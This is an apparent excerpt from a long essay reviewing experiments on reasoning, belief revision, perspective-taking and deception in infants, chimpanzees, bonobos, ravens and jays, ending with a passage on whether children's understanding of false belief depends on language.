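Researchers can record where infants look to test those too young for competitive games with cups. For *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (2018), Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues showed short films to infants aged 12 and 19 months. In one, an umbrella and a doll with identical tops go behind a screen. A cup scoops up one of them, leaving only its top visible. The screen then drops to reveal the umbrella, so the doll must be in the cup. The umbrella leaves, and the cup reveals either the doll or, impossibly, an umbrella.

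The 19-month-olds looked at the impossible outcome for 10.5 seconds on average and at the possible one for 7.7 seconds. For 12-month-olds, the figures were 7.6 and 6.2 seconds. Both age groups also looked longer at the outcome that contradicted the inference in another version, where that outcome showed two different objects and the one that fitted the inference showed the same object twice. Seeing an umbrella twice in a row therefore probably doesn't explain the longer looks in the first version.

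Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues also recorded the infants' eyes when they could first work out what was in the cup. The infants' pupils widened more than when they had already seen which object went in. They shifted their gaze from the visible object to the cup on 71% of trials, compared with 50% when no inference was necessary. Adults watching similar films reacted similarly but faster.

This is good evidence that infants with very little language can work out what they haven't seen, but weaker evidence that they use "or" and "not". An infant who guessed that the umbrella was in the cup would have to change its guess on seeing the umbrella elsewhere, and that effort might widen its pupils. An infant who guessed the doll would have been right. Both would then be surprised by an umbrella in the cup. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues reply that working through alternatives already requires representing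 them. That is true of an infant who considers a list of options, but less clearly so of one who makes a single guess and replaces it only if it turns out to be wrong.

Infants can use such conclusions to learn other things. In *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, infants who had worked out which object was hidden used this to learn which object a person preferred. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, found that 36 toddlers, mostly two-year-olds, eliminated alternatives to learn a word, learn about a person and find the winner of a race. The toddlers could already talk but had little experience with logical words. Their success suggests that toddlers can reason by elimination about more than hidden objects.

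### Logic without "not"

Bermúdez can accept that apes and infants draw these inferences, even though he holds that people need language to apply "not" to a whole thought. He suggests that creatures without language use pairs of contrary concepts, such as present and absent. An ape could then reason as follows:

1. The food is absent from the left cup.
2. If it is absent from the left cup, it is present in the right one.
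3. So it is present in the right cup.

Bermúdez treats the second step as an expectation that one state of affairs goes with another, much like expecting thunder after lightning. On his account, the ape thinks about food and cups without considering whether any thought is true. This kind of reasoning is less general, because "absent" applies only to things that could be somewhere, whereas "not" can deny any thought, including "If it's Monday, the shop is shut".

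*The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy* (Feiman, Mody and Carey, 2022) also discusses contrary concepts, alongside negation. Mody and Carey had earlier suggested that toddlers might think of a cup as empty without having a general concept of "not". Jacob doubts that "empty" and "not" are so different here, because a cup is always empty *of* something. To think that a cup has no ball in it, a toddler must have some idea of the ball that would make the thought false. Bermúdez could reply that this is still a thought about balls and cups, and that the toddler may be unable to deny anything else.

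Contrary concepts would also be enough to pass the four-cup test, since an animal could learn that food absent from one cup is present in its partner. So an animal's success wouldn't refute Bermúdez, and its failure must have some other cause, such as poor memory. A better test of his view would require an animal to deny something that has no ready opposite, but it is hard to see how to do this without words.

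### Do apes consider more than one possibility?

Brian Leahy and Susan Carey (2020) turned the idea of guessing into a general theory. They argue that young children and animals imagine a single outcome and treat it as real, without recognising that it is only a possibility. Learning words such as "might" helps children develop the concept of possibility. The theory is about learning to reason, so adults may no longer need those words.

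Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, tested whether nine chimpanzees were as confident in a guess as in something they had seen, as they should be if they treated guesses as facts. Each chose one of two cups that might hold a grape, and could then keep that choice or swap it for half a grape in plain view. They took the half grape on about 11% of trials when they had seen where the grape went, compared with about 53% when a screen had blocked their view.

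The chimpanzees might have learned to play safe whenever they saw a screen. The next experiment always used a screen, which hid either one cup or two. With one cup, the grape had to be in it, and the chimpanzees took the half grape about 11% of the time. With two cups, they did so about 37% of the time. This difference is hard to explain if they treated their guess about which of the two cups held the grape as a fact.

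In the final experiment, the chimpanzees saw what was in the cup they hadn't chosen before deciding whether to swap. They took the half grape on about 71% of trials when the unchosen cup held the whole grape, but on only about 13% when it was empty. They evidently understood that what was in one cup affected what could be in the other. But a guesser would behave the same way, because seeing the grape elsewhere would show that its guess was wrong. The strongest evidence against Leahy and Carey is therefore that the chimpanzees were less confident before they had any new information.

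Another test requires preparing for two outcomes at once. Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf dropped a reward into an upside-down Y-shaped tube, and the only sure way to catch it was to cover both exits. Children usually learn to do this between three and five years old. Five of the 14 apes and monkeys Redshaw and Suddendorf tested covered both exits at some point, but all five went back to covering one.

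Engelmann and colleagues suspected that the action was too unnatural for chimpanzees, so in 2023 they tried a different one. The chimpanzees could hold a platform steady so that a stone falling through a tube would not tip food off it. When a forked tube could send the stone to either of two platforms, they steadied both on 72% of trials. When a single tube could send it to only one of the platforms, they still steadied both on 49%.

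In *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* (2024), Redshaw and Suddendorf suggest that the chimpanzees may simply have wanted both pieces of food, and that a tube above each platform may have drawn more attention to both. The experimenters, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues, accept in *Modal reasoning in non-human animals* (2024) that the tubes may have had this effect. But they point to an earlier experiment in which chimpanzees stopped searching once they had found a reward in the first box, which they wouldn't have done if they just wanted the contents of both boxes. They also acknowledge that chimpanzees have passed some of their tests of possibility and failed others, and they propose that researchers on both sides design the next tests together.

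### Five experiments on changing one's mind

Eliminating an empty cup is simple because the evidence is conclusive, but most evidence is not. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) studied how chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda deal with clues of different strengths in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*. Between 15 and 23 chimpanzees took part in each of the five experiments, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

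In the first two experiments, 15 chimpanzees got a clue that food was in one box, chose a box, got a clue favouring the other box, and chose again. A strong clue might be a view of the food through a window, and a weak one a rattling sound. *Chimps Can Revise Beliefs When Confronted With Conflicting Evidence. Can You?* (Luntz, 2025) describes a ranking of clues with sight first, then sound, then traces such as crumbs. In both experiments, the chimpanzees were much more likely to change their minds if the weaker clue came first.

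A rational reasoner would stay with its first choice or switch depending on which evidence is stronger. Suppose that seeing food multiplies the odds in favour of a box by nine, while hearing a rattle multiplies them by two. A chimpanzee that sees food in box A and then hears a rattle from box B should favour A by nine to two and stay with A. If it first hears the rattle from A and then sees food in B, it should favour B by nine to two and switch.

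Schleihauf and colleagues found that a formal model of rational belief revision predicted the chimpanzees' choices. They also compared the choices with simpler strategies. Always following the latest clue doesn't fit the results, because a chimpanzee using that strategy would switch whichever clue came first. But in these two experiments, a chimpanzee that noticed only the most striking clue would make the same choices as a rational one. In *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*, Engelmann told Live Science that an animal can revise its beliefs without really thinking about the evidence.

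The third experiment therefore used three boxes, one with a strong clue, one with a weak clue and one with none. The experimenter took away the box with the strong clue before the chimpanzees could choose. They mostly chose the box with the weak clue, so they hadn't ignored the weak clue in favour of the strong one.

The fourth experiment tested whether chimpanzees add clues together. They got a strong clue that one box contained food and heard a rattle from the other. Then they heard either the same rattle again or a second piece of food dropping into the box that had rattled. They were more likely to switch to that box after hearing the food drop. Repeating the rattle adds hardly any evidence, whereas the sound of another piece dropping is a separate reason to think the box contains food. But that sound also suggests that the box contains more food, so the chimpanzees may have switched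 for the larger reward.

### When the apple is a picture and the rattle is a stone

The fifth experiment used defeaters, which weaken the support for a belief without supporting a rival belief, as the date on Ana's timetable did. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, a 2026 summary of the research, describes how 22 chimpanzees responded when the experimenters undermined a clue the animals had already used.

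In the visual version, a chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that box. The experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it. In the comparison condition, the screen was clear, so the chimpanzee still had good reason to think it had seen food. In the auditory version, the chimpanzee chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter revealed that it contained either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not.

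The chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often when the experimenter had undermined the clue, and the effect was similar for pictures and sounds. The leaf makes this result much more convincing, because if the chimpanzees were only put off by finding something inedible, they should have abandoned the box as readily when it held a leaf as when it held a stone. The experimenters had expected the chimpanzees to fail.

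The 2026 summary also reports a newer experiment with 22 chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee chose a location with or without evidence, and a competitor then chose the other location. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had evidence, even if it couldn't see the evidence itself. It changed its mind more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only the chimpanzee did.

This result is much weaker than the others. Its p-value was 0.043, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if there were no real effect. The comparison also changes two things at once, so a chimpanzee that ignored the competitor might still switch more often when it had no evidence of its own, because it would have less reason to stay. The difference therefore doesn't establish that chimpanzees weigh a competitor's evidence, let alone that they think of the competitor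 as having a belief that might be false.

### A thought about evidence, or about boxes and noises?

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees explicitly represent and weigh their evidence, which they consider a form of metacognition. Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that when someone changes their mind because a reason is defeated, this is evidence that they are aware of why they hold a belief. Cathal O'Madagain, a cognitive scientist who wasn't involved, also considers the fifth experiment crucial. He told Live Science that the chimpanzees must have kept track of their original information, since the later information mattered only because of it.

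If this is right, chimpanzees have second-order thoughts without language, and Bermúdez is wrong about one of his main cases. But a chimpanzee could also respond to the stone by thinking only about boxes, food and noises.

Suppose a weak clue favours box B, so that the food is in box A on 40 of 100 trials. Someone also puts a stone in A on one trial in ten, regardless of where the food is, so A contains a stone on four of the 40 trials with food and six of the 60 without. Box A will rattle on 46 trials, the 40 with food and the six with only a stone. A chimpanzee that hears the rattle should therefore think there is an 87% chance of food in A (40 out of 46). If it then sees a stone in A, only the ten trials with stones are relevant. Four of those have food, so the chance falls to 40% and the chimpanzee should switch to B. A leaf makes no noise, so finding one instead leaves the chance at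 87%.

A chimpanzee that reasoned roughly like this would need a good understanding of what makes boxes rattle and, as O'Madagain says, would have to remember the rattle. But it wouldn't have to think about its belief or its reason for holding it. The picture is even easier to explain this way, because the chimpanzee only has to realise that the thing behind the glass was not an apple.

Some evidence suggests that chimpanzees have trouble with causes of this kind. In one experiment in *Inferring Unseen Causes*, they performed at chance when they had to use a sound to work out where a ball had landed. This is weak evidence against their having a detailed causal model. But the experimenter showed Schleihauf and colleagues' chimpanzees the stone, so they didn't have to imagine it.

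The same explanation could apply to people. Ana could stop trusting her timetable just because she knows that shops change their hours and old timetables go out of date. She needn't think "My reason for believing this is weak", though she could if her flatmate challenged her. So if the chimpanzees' behaviour doesn't require second-order thought, much human self-correction may not require it either. Bermúdez could still hold that examining one's reasons needs language, but people could correct many of their mistakes without examining their reasons.

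A third explanation may lie between these two. In *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, a philosophical paper that appeared shortly before the chimpanzee study, Melis and Blakey (2025) argue that responding to some defeaters is a basic form of reflection that doesn't require thoughts about thoughts. Suppose a colleague, Sam, keeps promising to come to meetings and doesn't turn up. Someone who concludes that Sam is unreliable has judged a source of evidence, but the judgement is about Sam rather than about a belief.

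A critic could object that Sam is unreliable as a source of evidence *for believing* something, so the judgement still refers to a belief. Melis and Blakey accept that a full understanding of evidence involves referring to beliefs. But they argue that children can begin with a partial understanding, just as they can recognise glasses before they can explain how a glass differs from a cup. This seems a reasonable account of how children might learn to reflect on their reasons. It also means that a chimpanzee might treat a rattle as a bad clue without the kind of thought that Bermúdez says requires language.

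Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal minds, is similarly cautious in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*. He agrees that the chimpanzees have a complex awareness, but leaves open what they are representing and says they may think mainly in pictures. Schleihauf suggests in the same article that humans are special because they discuss their beliefs and ask each other for reasons.

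One way to test for a more general understanding of evidence is to see whether an animal that has learned to distrust a source also distrusts new kinds of clue from it. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, tried this with 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. One person reliably indicated where a reward was, while another was right only half the time. Both people twice changed how they gave clues, for example from crouching by a screen to making a sound. A subject that had judged the second person unreliable should have been wary of that person's new clues from the start.

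All three groups followed the two people about equally often, and followed both less as the experiment went on. This suggests that they noticed something was wrong but didn't work out which person was responsible. Adults do respond selectively to unreliable sources, according to *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*. A test like this would reveal more about chimpanzees than another test with a stone in a box, because what they know about stones and rattles wouldn't help them decide whom to trust.

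## Can animals take another's viewpoint and deceive?

When a chimpanzee in a group finds food, a higher-ranking rival may take it. A chimpanzee that could tell what its rival had seen would know which food was safe to approach. If it could also control what its rival believed, it could send the rival to the wrong place.

Animals often mislead others without understanding their viewpoint. A moth that looks like bark fools birds by sitting still. A plover that drags its wing as if injured can draw a fox away from its nest, but evolution could have produced this display in a bird with no idea of what foxes think. Animals can also learn a misleading trick from its results, as a dog might learn to limp because limping gets it attention.

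Some deception requires representing what another individual believes. Suppose Ana gives her brother an old timetable to make him believe that the shop is shut. She wouldn't bother if he had just walked past and seen the lights on. Hiding doesn't require representing a belief. If Ana drinks the last of the milk behind a closed door, she only has to consider what her brother can see.

### Food that a rival cannot see

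In the 1990s, laboratory tests suggested that chimpanzees understood very little about seeing. When they could beg for food from either of two people, they preferred a person facing them to one with her back turned. But they were as likely to beg from a person with a bucket over his head as from a person without one.

The primatologist Brian Hare and his colleagues suspected that the situation was too unnatural, since chimpanzees normally compete for food rather than ask for it. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare, Call and colleagues, 2000), they put a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee in rooms on opposite sides of a third room containing two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. The subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often. They had a small head start, and on some trials the dominant's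 door was shut when they chose, so they weren't simply avoiding the piece the dominant was moving towards.

Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, tested whether chimpanzees also keep track of what a rival saw earlier. An experimenter placed one piece of food on the subordinate's side of one of two barriers. The dominant watched this in one condition but not in another. In a third, the dominant watched, but the experimenter then shut its door and moved the food to the other barrier. In every condition, the subordinate saw where the food went and whether the dominant was watching.

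Eight of the nine subordinates got more food when the dominant hadn't seen any of the hiding than when it had, and the ninth did equally well. The counts were the same when the dominant had seen the food hidden but not moved. In a second experiment, subordinates also got more food when the experimenters replaced a dominant that had watched the hiding with one that hadn't, so they seem to have remembered which rival had seen it.

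Subordinates were more willing to go for the food when it was moved after the first hiding, even though dominants had watched that hiding. This is evidence against the explanation that a dominant staring at food simply frightens subordinates away. But in a third experiment with two pieces of food, only one of which the dominant had seen in its final place, subordinates had no significant preference for the other piece. Hare and colleagues attribute this to the changed nature of the competition, which is possible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

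Braeuer, Call and Tomasello later confirmed in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation* that subordinates prefer food a dominant can't see, but found that this preference depended on the space where the animals competed. It is less clear whether chimpanzees take account of what others can hear. Braeuer and colleagues found that they don't when competing for food, whereas Melis, Call and Tomasello had reported in 2006 that chimpanzees conceal sounds as well as sights.

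None of this shows that chimpanzees understand false beliefs. A subordinate whose rival didn't see the food being moved only has to realise that the rival hasn't seen where it is now. It needn't expect the rival to search behind the wrong barrier. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded from a later competition experiment that chimpanzees know what others know but not what they believe.

### Rules about behaviour

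The psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Derek Penn doubt that these animals are thinking about seeing. A chimpanzee can observe things like where another is facing and whether anything is in the way, but not the seeing itself. So it could follow a rule such as "Leave food alone if a dominant has faced it with nothing in between" without any idea that the dominant saw the food. Robert Lurz calls this the "logical problem". Any cue an animal might use to work out what another sees could also let it predict directly what the other will do.

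The primatologist Andrew Whiten suggested looking for signs that an animal links many cues to many responses through a single inner state. Suppose ravens use four cues to tell that a rival is watching, and respond in three ways. Linking every cue directly to every response takes twelve rules, but linking them all through one inner state takes seven. A raven with such a state could learn a fifth cue and immediately make all three responses to it. Doing so would be good evidence for the inner state, but the state might be a sense that its food is at risk and have nothing to do with seeing.

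In 1998, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a more direct test of whether an animal understands what others can see. As *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* describes it, a chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles of different colours, one transparent and one opaque, and then meets others wearing them. It has never observed how anyone behaves in either pair, so it can't have learned a rule from their behaviour. To know which of them can see, it has to rely on its own experience of wearing the goggles.

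Chimpanzees have had mixed results on tests of whether they use their own experience to judge what others can see. They didn't prefer to beg from a person in a see-through mask over a person in an opaque one. But when Karg and colleagues (2015) made the test competitive, chimpanzees tried to steal food more often from behind an opaque screen than from behind a similar-looking one they had previously seen through.

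In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) adapted the idea for ravens, which hide food and steal from each other's stores. Each raven hid food in a room with two windows into the next room. When another raven could watch through the windows, the ravens hiding food finished sooner and went back less often to improve their hiding places. The ravens then learned to look through a peephole in a window cover, watch a person hide cheese in the next room, and go round to find it.

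In the test, the windows were covered but one peephole was open. A loudspeaker next door played raven sounds, but no raven was there. The nine ravens hid their food faster and went back to it less often than when the windows were covered and both peepholes were shut. They had no gaze to follow and had never seen another raven use a peephole.

Bugnyar and colleagues conclude that the ravens reacted in the peephole condition as they did when another bird was watching. This is hard to establish with only nine birds. The difference in speed between the peephole and open-window conditions fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). The ravens also showed no clear preference for the part of the room that couldn't be seen through the peephole. On average, they hid food 2.8 times there and 1.8 times in view, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

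A sceptic can still say that the ravens learned that a peephole is a small window, and that they are careful when they hear a raven on the other side of any opening. But that explanation is no longer a rule about gaze. To explain each new result, the sceptic has to credit the animal with a better grasp of openings, barriers and lines of sight, which would produce much of the behaviour we would expect from an animal that understands seeing.

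### Do apes expect others to act on false beliefs?

Great apes repeatedly failed early versions of the false-belief task. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, tried one that required no choice or response to a question. While an eye tracker recorded their gaze, 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched a short drama:

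1. A person in a King Kong suit hides in one of two haystacks while a man watches.
2. The man goes out through a door.
3. King Kong moves to the other haystack, then runs away.
4. The man comes back with a stick and walks towards a point midway between the haystacks.

If an ape expects the man to act on his false belief, it should look at the first haystack. King Kong has gone, so his real location won't attract the ape's attention. In another version, King Kong changes haystacks before the man leaves, so the ape should look at the second. A different film used the same plot with a stone under one of two boxes.

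In the haystack film, 20 apes looked first at the place where the man should search and 10 at the other. In the box film, 17 looked first at the correct box and 5 at the other. If apes looked at random, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur about 10% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 17 to 5 about 2% of the time. In the versions where the man missed the move, the apes couldn't have succeeded just by looking at the last hiding place. Their first looks still favoured the correct place, by 10 to 6 and 9 to 3.

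Heyes suggested that movements in the films might have drawn the apes' attention to one side, whatever they understood about the man. The experimenters made a version with inanimate objects in place of the characters. Apes watching this version looked in anticipation much less often and had no significant preference for the correct place.

The apes could also have succeeded by using a simple rule, that people look for things where they last saw them. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues therefore combined the box film with the goggles idea in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019). Forty-seven apes first saw a white cloth barrier up close. It was opaque for about half of them and see-through for the rest, but the two versions looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched a film in which the man went behind such a barrier while King Kong moved the object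 and took it away. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque should expect the man to search the first box. Those that knew it as see-through should think he had watched the object leave, and so have no particular expectation about where he would search.

| Test | First look where a mistaken man would search | First look at the other place | Looked at neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks | 20 | 10 | 10 |
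| Haystacks, repeated with the same apes | 19 | 12 | 9 |
| Boxes | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| Boxes, opaque barrier | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Boxes, see-through barrier | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The apes' first looks did not differ significantly between the two barriers, but the time they spent looking at each box did (p = 0.033). During the six seconds when the man reached between the boxes, only the opaque-barrier group looked significantly longer at the first box than at the second. Earlier studies had used both measures, and Kano and colleagues note that looking time tends to give more consistent results. Still, the conclusion depends on one of two measures and on the 30 apes that looked at either box.

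The practice films shown before the 2016 tests give another reason for caution. In these films the man saw where King Kong or the stone went, but the apes' first looks were still not reliably correct. On the second practice film, 18 first looks were correct and 15 were wrong for the haystacks, and 16 were correct and 10 were wrong for the boxes. It is strange that the apes predicted the man's actions better when he was mistaken than when he wasn't, though they may have needed the practice films to learn the plot.

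The method is also in doubt because Krupenye and colleagues modelled it on an experiment with two-year-olds that other researchers have had trouble repeating. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) tested 160 toddlers and found that only about half looked to the right place even when they didn't have to consider a false belief. They concluded that the method can't measure false-belief understanding at that age. Kano and colleagues suggest that the ape films may have worked better because they were more exciting, but another laboratory should test this with apes that haven't seen the films.

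Another team, led by David Buttelmann, tested apes with a task based on helping instead of looking. They reported in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* that apes responded differently to a person depending on whether the person's belief was true. Macaques, by contrast, have failed false-belief tests based on looking time, according to *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex*.

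Even if the ape results hold up, the apes may not be representing beliefs. The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill propose that people have a simple system that records where someone last encountered an object and predicts that they will look for it there. Such a system is enough to pass the tests with haystacks and boxes, but not to understand mistakes about what an object is. If Ana's brother puts salt in his tea, she can explain this by saying he thinks it's sugar. A record of where he last encountered the salt and the sugar wouldn't explain it, because he knows where the white powder is. Kano and colleagues accept that they need tests with mistakes of this kind to find out whether apes represent beliefs or only something like them.

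### Bonobos that point for a partner

Many of these experiments can't show whether an animal recognises another's ignorance. A subordinate chimpanzee could avoid food that a dominant knows about, and approach any other food without considering the dominant's mind. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, looked for behaviour that a partner's ignorance would prompt. One experimenter hid food under one of three cups while a bonobo watched. A second experimenter sat behind a barrier that had a window on some trials and was opaque on others. Once the food was hidden, he looked at the cups, wondered aloud where the food was, and waited ten seconds before reaching for one. If he found the food, the bonobo got it.

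Three male bonobos each had 24 trials of both kinds. They pointed to the cup more often and sooner when their partner hadn't seen the hiding. One of them, Nyota, also took part in a control test and rarely pointed when there was nobody to point for. Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three bonobos had communicated more with the ignorant partner, but she would like to see a study with more animals.

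Tibor Tauzin, who had earlier found no such effect in a larger group of apes, thinks the bonobos may have learned when pointing helps them get food. In *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (2025), he points out that the trials with a window were almost the same as the practice trials, where the bonobos got food without pointing. With the opaque barrier, a bonobo that didn't point got food only when its partner guessed correctly, one time in three. But Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos' behaviour changed with experience during the test.

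Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, raise a better objection. A prisoner chained in a dungeon, with the key lying outside the window, would point at the key when a stranger walked past, without knowing anything about what the stranger knows. Likewise, a bonobo might point whenever it doesn't already expect its partner to find the food. It would then represent the partner's knowledge in one condition and nothing about what the partner knows in the other. They suggest testing whether bonobos would be surprised if an ignorant person found food on the first try among 50 hiding places.

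These bonobos are also not ideal examples of minds without language, because one of them, Kanzi, had learned to communicate with symbols called lexigrams. *A bonobo tracks imaginary juice* describes a 2026 study in which he kept track of pretend juice and told pretend grapes from real ones. This suggests that an ape can think of a situation that differs from reality, as anyone who understands a false belief must do. But Kanzi is a single ape with unusual training. Crockford and colleagues found in 2012 that wild chimpanzees, which have no such training, gave more warning calls about a snake when the others nearby didn't know about it. In the wild, however, it is hard to rule out that the callers were reacting to the others' behavior rather than to what they knew.

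### Withholding, hiding and misleading

Primatologists have many stories about apes and monkeys that seem to deceive each other. Jane Goodall described a chimpanzee that noticed fruit in a tree and didn't look at it again until the others had left. Frans de Waal saw chimpanzees cover their fearful grimaces with their hands. In the 1980s, Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne collected such reports from fieldworkers and called the behaviour "tactical deception", a term that describes what the behaviour achieves without implying that the animal wants anyone to have a false belief.

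The reports show how varied this behaviour is, but they can't show what causes it. An observer who sees a monkey keep quiet about food doesn't know how often the same monkey called out and lost its meal. Observers are also more likely to record a successful trick than the many times an animal did something similar to no effect.

Experimenters can watch deceptive behaviour develop, and in the first major experiment it developed slowly. In 1979, Guy Woodruff and David Premack trained four chimpanzees to show people where food was. They then introduced one person who shared the food and another, wearing a mask, who kept it. *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2006) reports that only two chimpanzees learned to stop helping the masked person, and that it took them dozens of trials. By then, they may just have learned that they lose food when they show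 it to someone in a mask.

Hare and colleagues therefore tested what chimpanzees do without training. A person sat in a booth with food on either side and pulled it away if he saw a chimpanzee coming for it. Eight chimpanzees each faced several versions of this problem. In one, the person's chest faced one piece of food while his head turned towards the other, and 67% of the time the chimpanzees approached the food he wasn't looking at. In another, they could approach behind a solid barrier that hid them completely or a split barrier that hid only part of their body. They chose the solid barrier 77% of the time.

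In both versions, the person took the food away whatever the chimpanzee did, so rewards in these tests couldn't have taught it to hide. Seven of the eight chimpanzees hid more often than chance overall, and they tended to do so from their first attempts. They weren't just trying to avoid seeing the person's face, because either barrier would have let them do that.

Chimpanzees sometimes walked away from the food first and then came back by a hidden route. They did this on about 15% of trials in the two tests where it could be useful, and never when the person had left the room. Hare and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzees were trying to hide that they were hiding. If so, they wanted to mislead the person about what they were doing, which is close to deception in the strict sense. But a chimpanzee might also have learned from living in a group that rivals relax when it moves away from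 food. There is good evidence that chimpanzees hide from others' view, but only suggestive evidence that they try to create a false impression.

Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton (2001) found something similar in scrub jays. Jays that had hidden food while another jay watched often moved it to new places later, when they were alone. Only jays that had stolen food from others did this. The birds seem to have used their own experience of stealing to predict what another jay would do, much as Heyes's goggles test requires.

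The jays were alone when they moved their food, but they could remember having been watched. According to *After 150 years of watching*, Penn and Povinelli therefore think the jays have learned to move food after being watched. This doesn't explain why having stolen food should make such a difference, though jays that steal may simply have learned that hidden food is easy to lose. *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’* presents a computer model that reproduces the behaviour without any understanding of other minds. In the model, stress makes jays hide food again. Stress doesn't explain the ravens' behaviour, because it should have made them go back to their food more often, and they went back less.

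Moving food doesn't require the jay to think that the thief will have a false belief, because the move protects the food equally well if the thief forgets the old hiding place. A jay that left a decoy in the old place only when a rival had watched it hide the food would be stronger evidence of such thinking.

### What children need in order to lie

Lying has a clearer definition than deception in general. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* defines it as saying something one believes to be false so that someone else will believe it. An animal without language can't lie in this sense, but only because lying requires saying something, and the animal may still intend to mislead.

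Children begin to lie spontaneously between the ages of two and three, before most of them pass the standard false-belief task. A two-year-old who says "I didn't do it" may only have learned that these words prevent a scolding. So a child's lie, like a chimpanzee's detour, may not reflect an understanding of what others believe.

An experiment by Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues (2015) provides the best evidence that understanding minds can lead to lying. They started with three-year-olds who didn't deceive, and taught some of them about beliefs and other mental states and others about physical concepts. The children who learned about mental states began to deceive consistently, and did so more than the others. The effect lasted over a month. Because the experimenters assigned the training, the result can't be explained by clever children being good at both lying and understanding people.

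But the training doesn't show which part of understanding minds was necessary. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times over about eight months. Children later lied more if they understood that people can want different things, understood that someone who hasn't seen something may not know about it, or were better at holding back a response. Understanding false belief did not predict later lying. But in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that among 109 preschoolers, those who understood false beliefs told more lies to help someone else.

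Some early lying may therefore require only an understanding that someone else doesn't know something. If a child knows that her mother didn't see her take the biscuit, and that admitting it will get her into trouble, she has enough reason to deny it. Chimpanzees competing for food show some sign of knowing what a rival hasn't seen. A lie is harder when it has to fit what the listener already believes, because the child has to think about what her mother has seen and heard, and avoid giving herself away in her next answer.

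Ding and colleagues' experiment suggests that talking about minds helps children learn to deceive. But they taught the children through conversation, so the experiment can't show whether a child could learn to deceive without language.

### Without words, and not yet shown

Chimpanzees and ravens almost certainly don't need language to consider what others can see, and chimpanzees use this ability to hide. Bermúdez can accept this, since he treats it as perceptual mindreading. The false-belief film experiments are a more serious problem for him, because he accepts the false-belief task as a test of whether a creature attributes beliefs. But he could reasonably wait for a firmer result, ideally one involving a mistake that a record of objects and places can't explain.

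No experiment has clearly shown an animal acting in order to give another a false belief. A convincing experiment would let a chimpanzee choose between several misleading clues and test whether it picks the one that would fool a particular rival, given what that rival has already seen. Repeated failures on a fair test would suggest a real limit, but they wouldn't show that a lack of language causes it, since chimpanzees also differ from children in their brains, upbringing and interest in sharing information.

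## Does human understanding of false belief depend on language?

Comparing people who have different amounts of language can show more about what language contributes to understanding false belief than comparing people with chimpanzees. Most deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language, and some of these children get very little language until they start school. Studies of them can help show whether people need language to learn about false beliefs, and studies of adults who have lost most of their language to a stroke can help show whether people still need it after they have learned.

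### Sentences or conversation?

The psychologist Jill de Villiers thinks that children learn to reason about false beliefs by mastering sentences like "Ana's brother thinks the shop is shut." The clause after "thinks", which linguists call a complement clause, can be false even when the whole sentence is true. Other clauses don't work like this. For example, "Ana's brother went home after the shop shut" can't be true unless the shop did shut.

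De Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, argue that a picture or a single word can't convey both what someone believes and that the belief is false. Suppose Ana's brother wrongly believes that a shop is shut, and Ana wants to predict what he will do. A picture of a shut shop doesn't show that this is only his opinion, or that he is wrong. Calling him "deluded" conveys that he is wrong but not what he believes, which Ana needs to know to predict his actions.

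De Villiers suggests that children can come to understand such sentences without already having the idea of a false belief, by starting with sentences about speech. "You said you fed the dog, but you didn't" has the same structure, and a child can hear what someone said and then check whether it was true. Once children understand the structure with "say", they can use it with "think", even though they can't hear what someone thinks.

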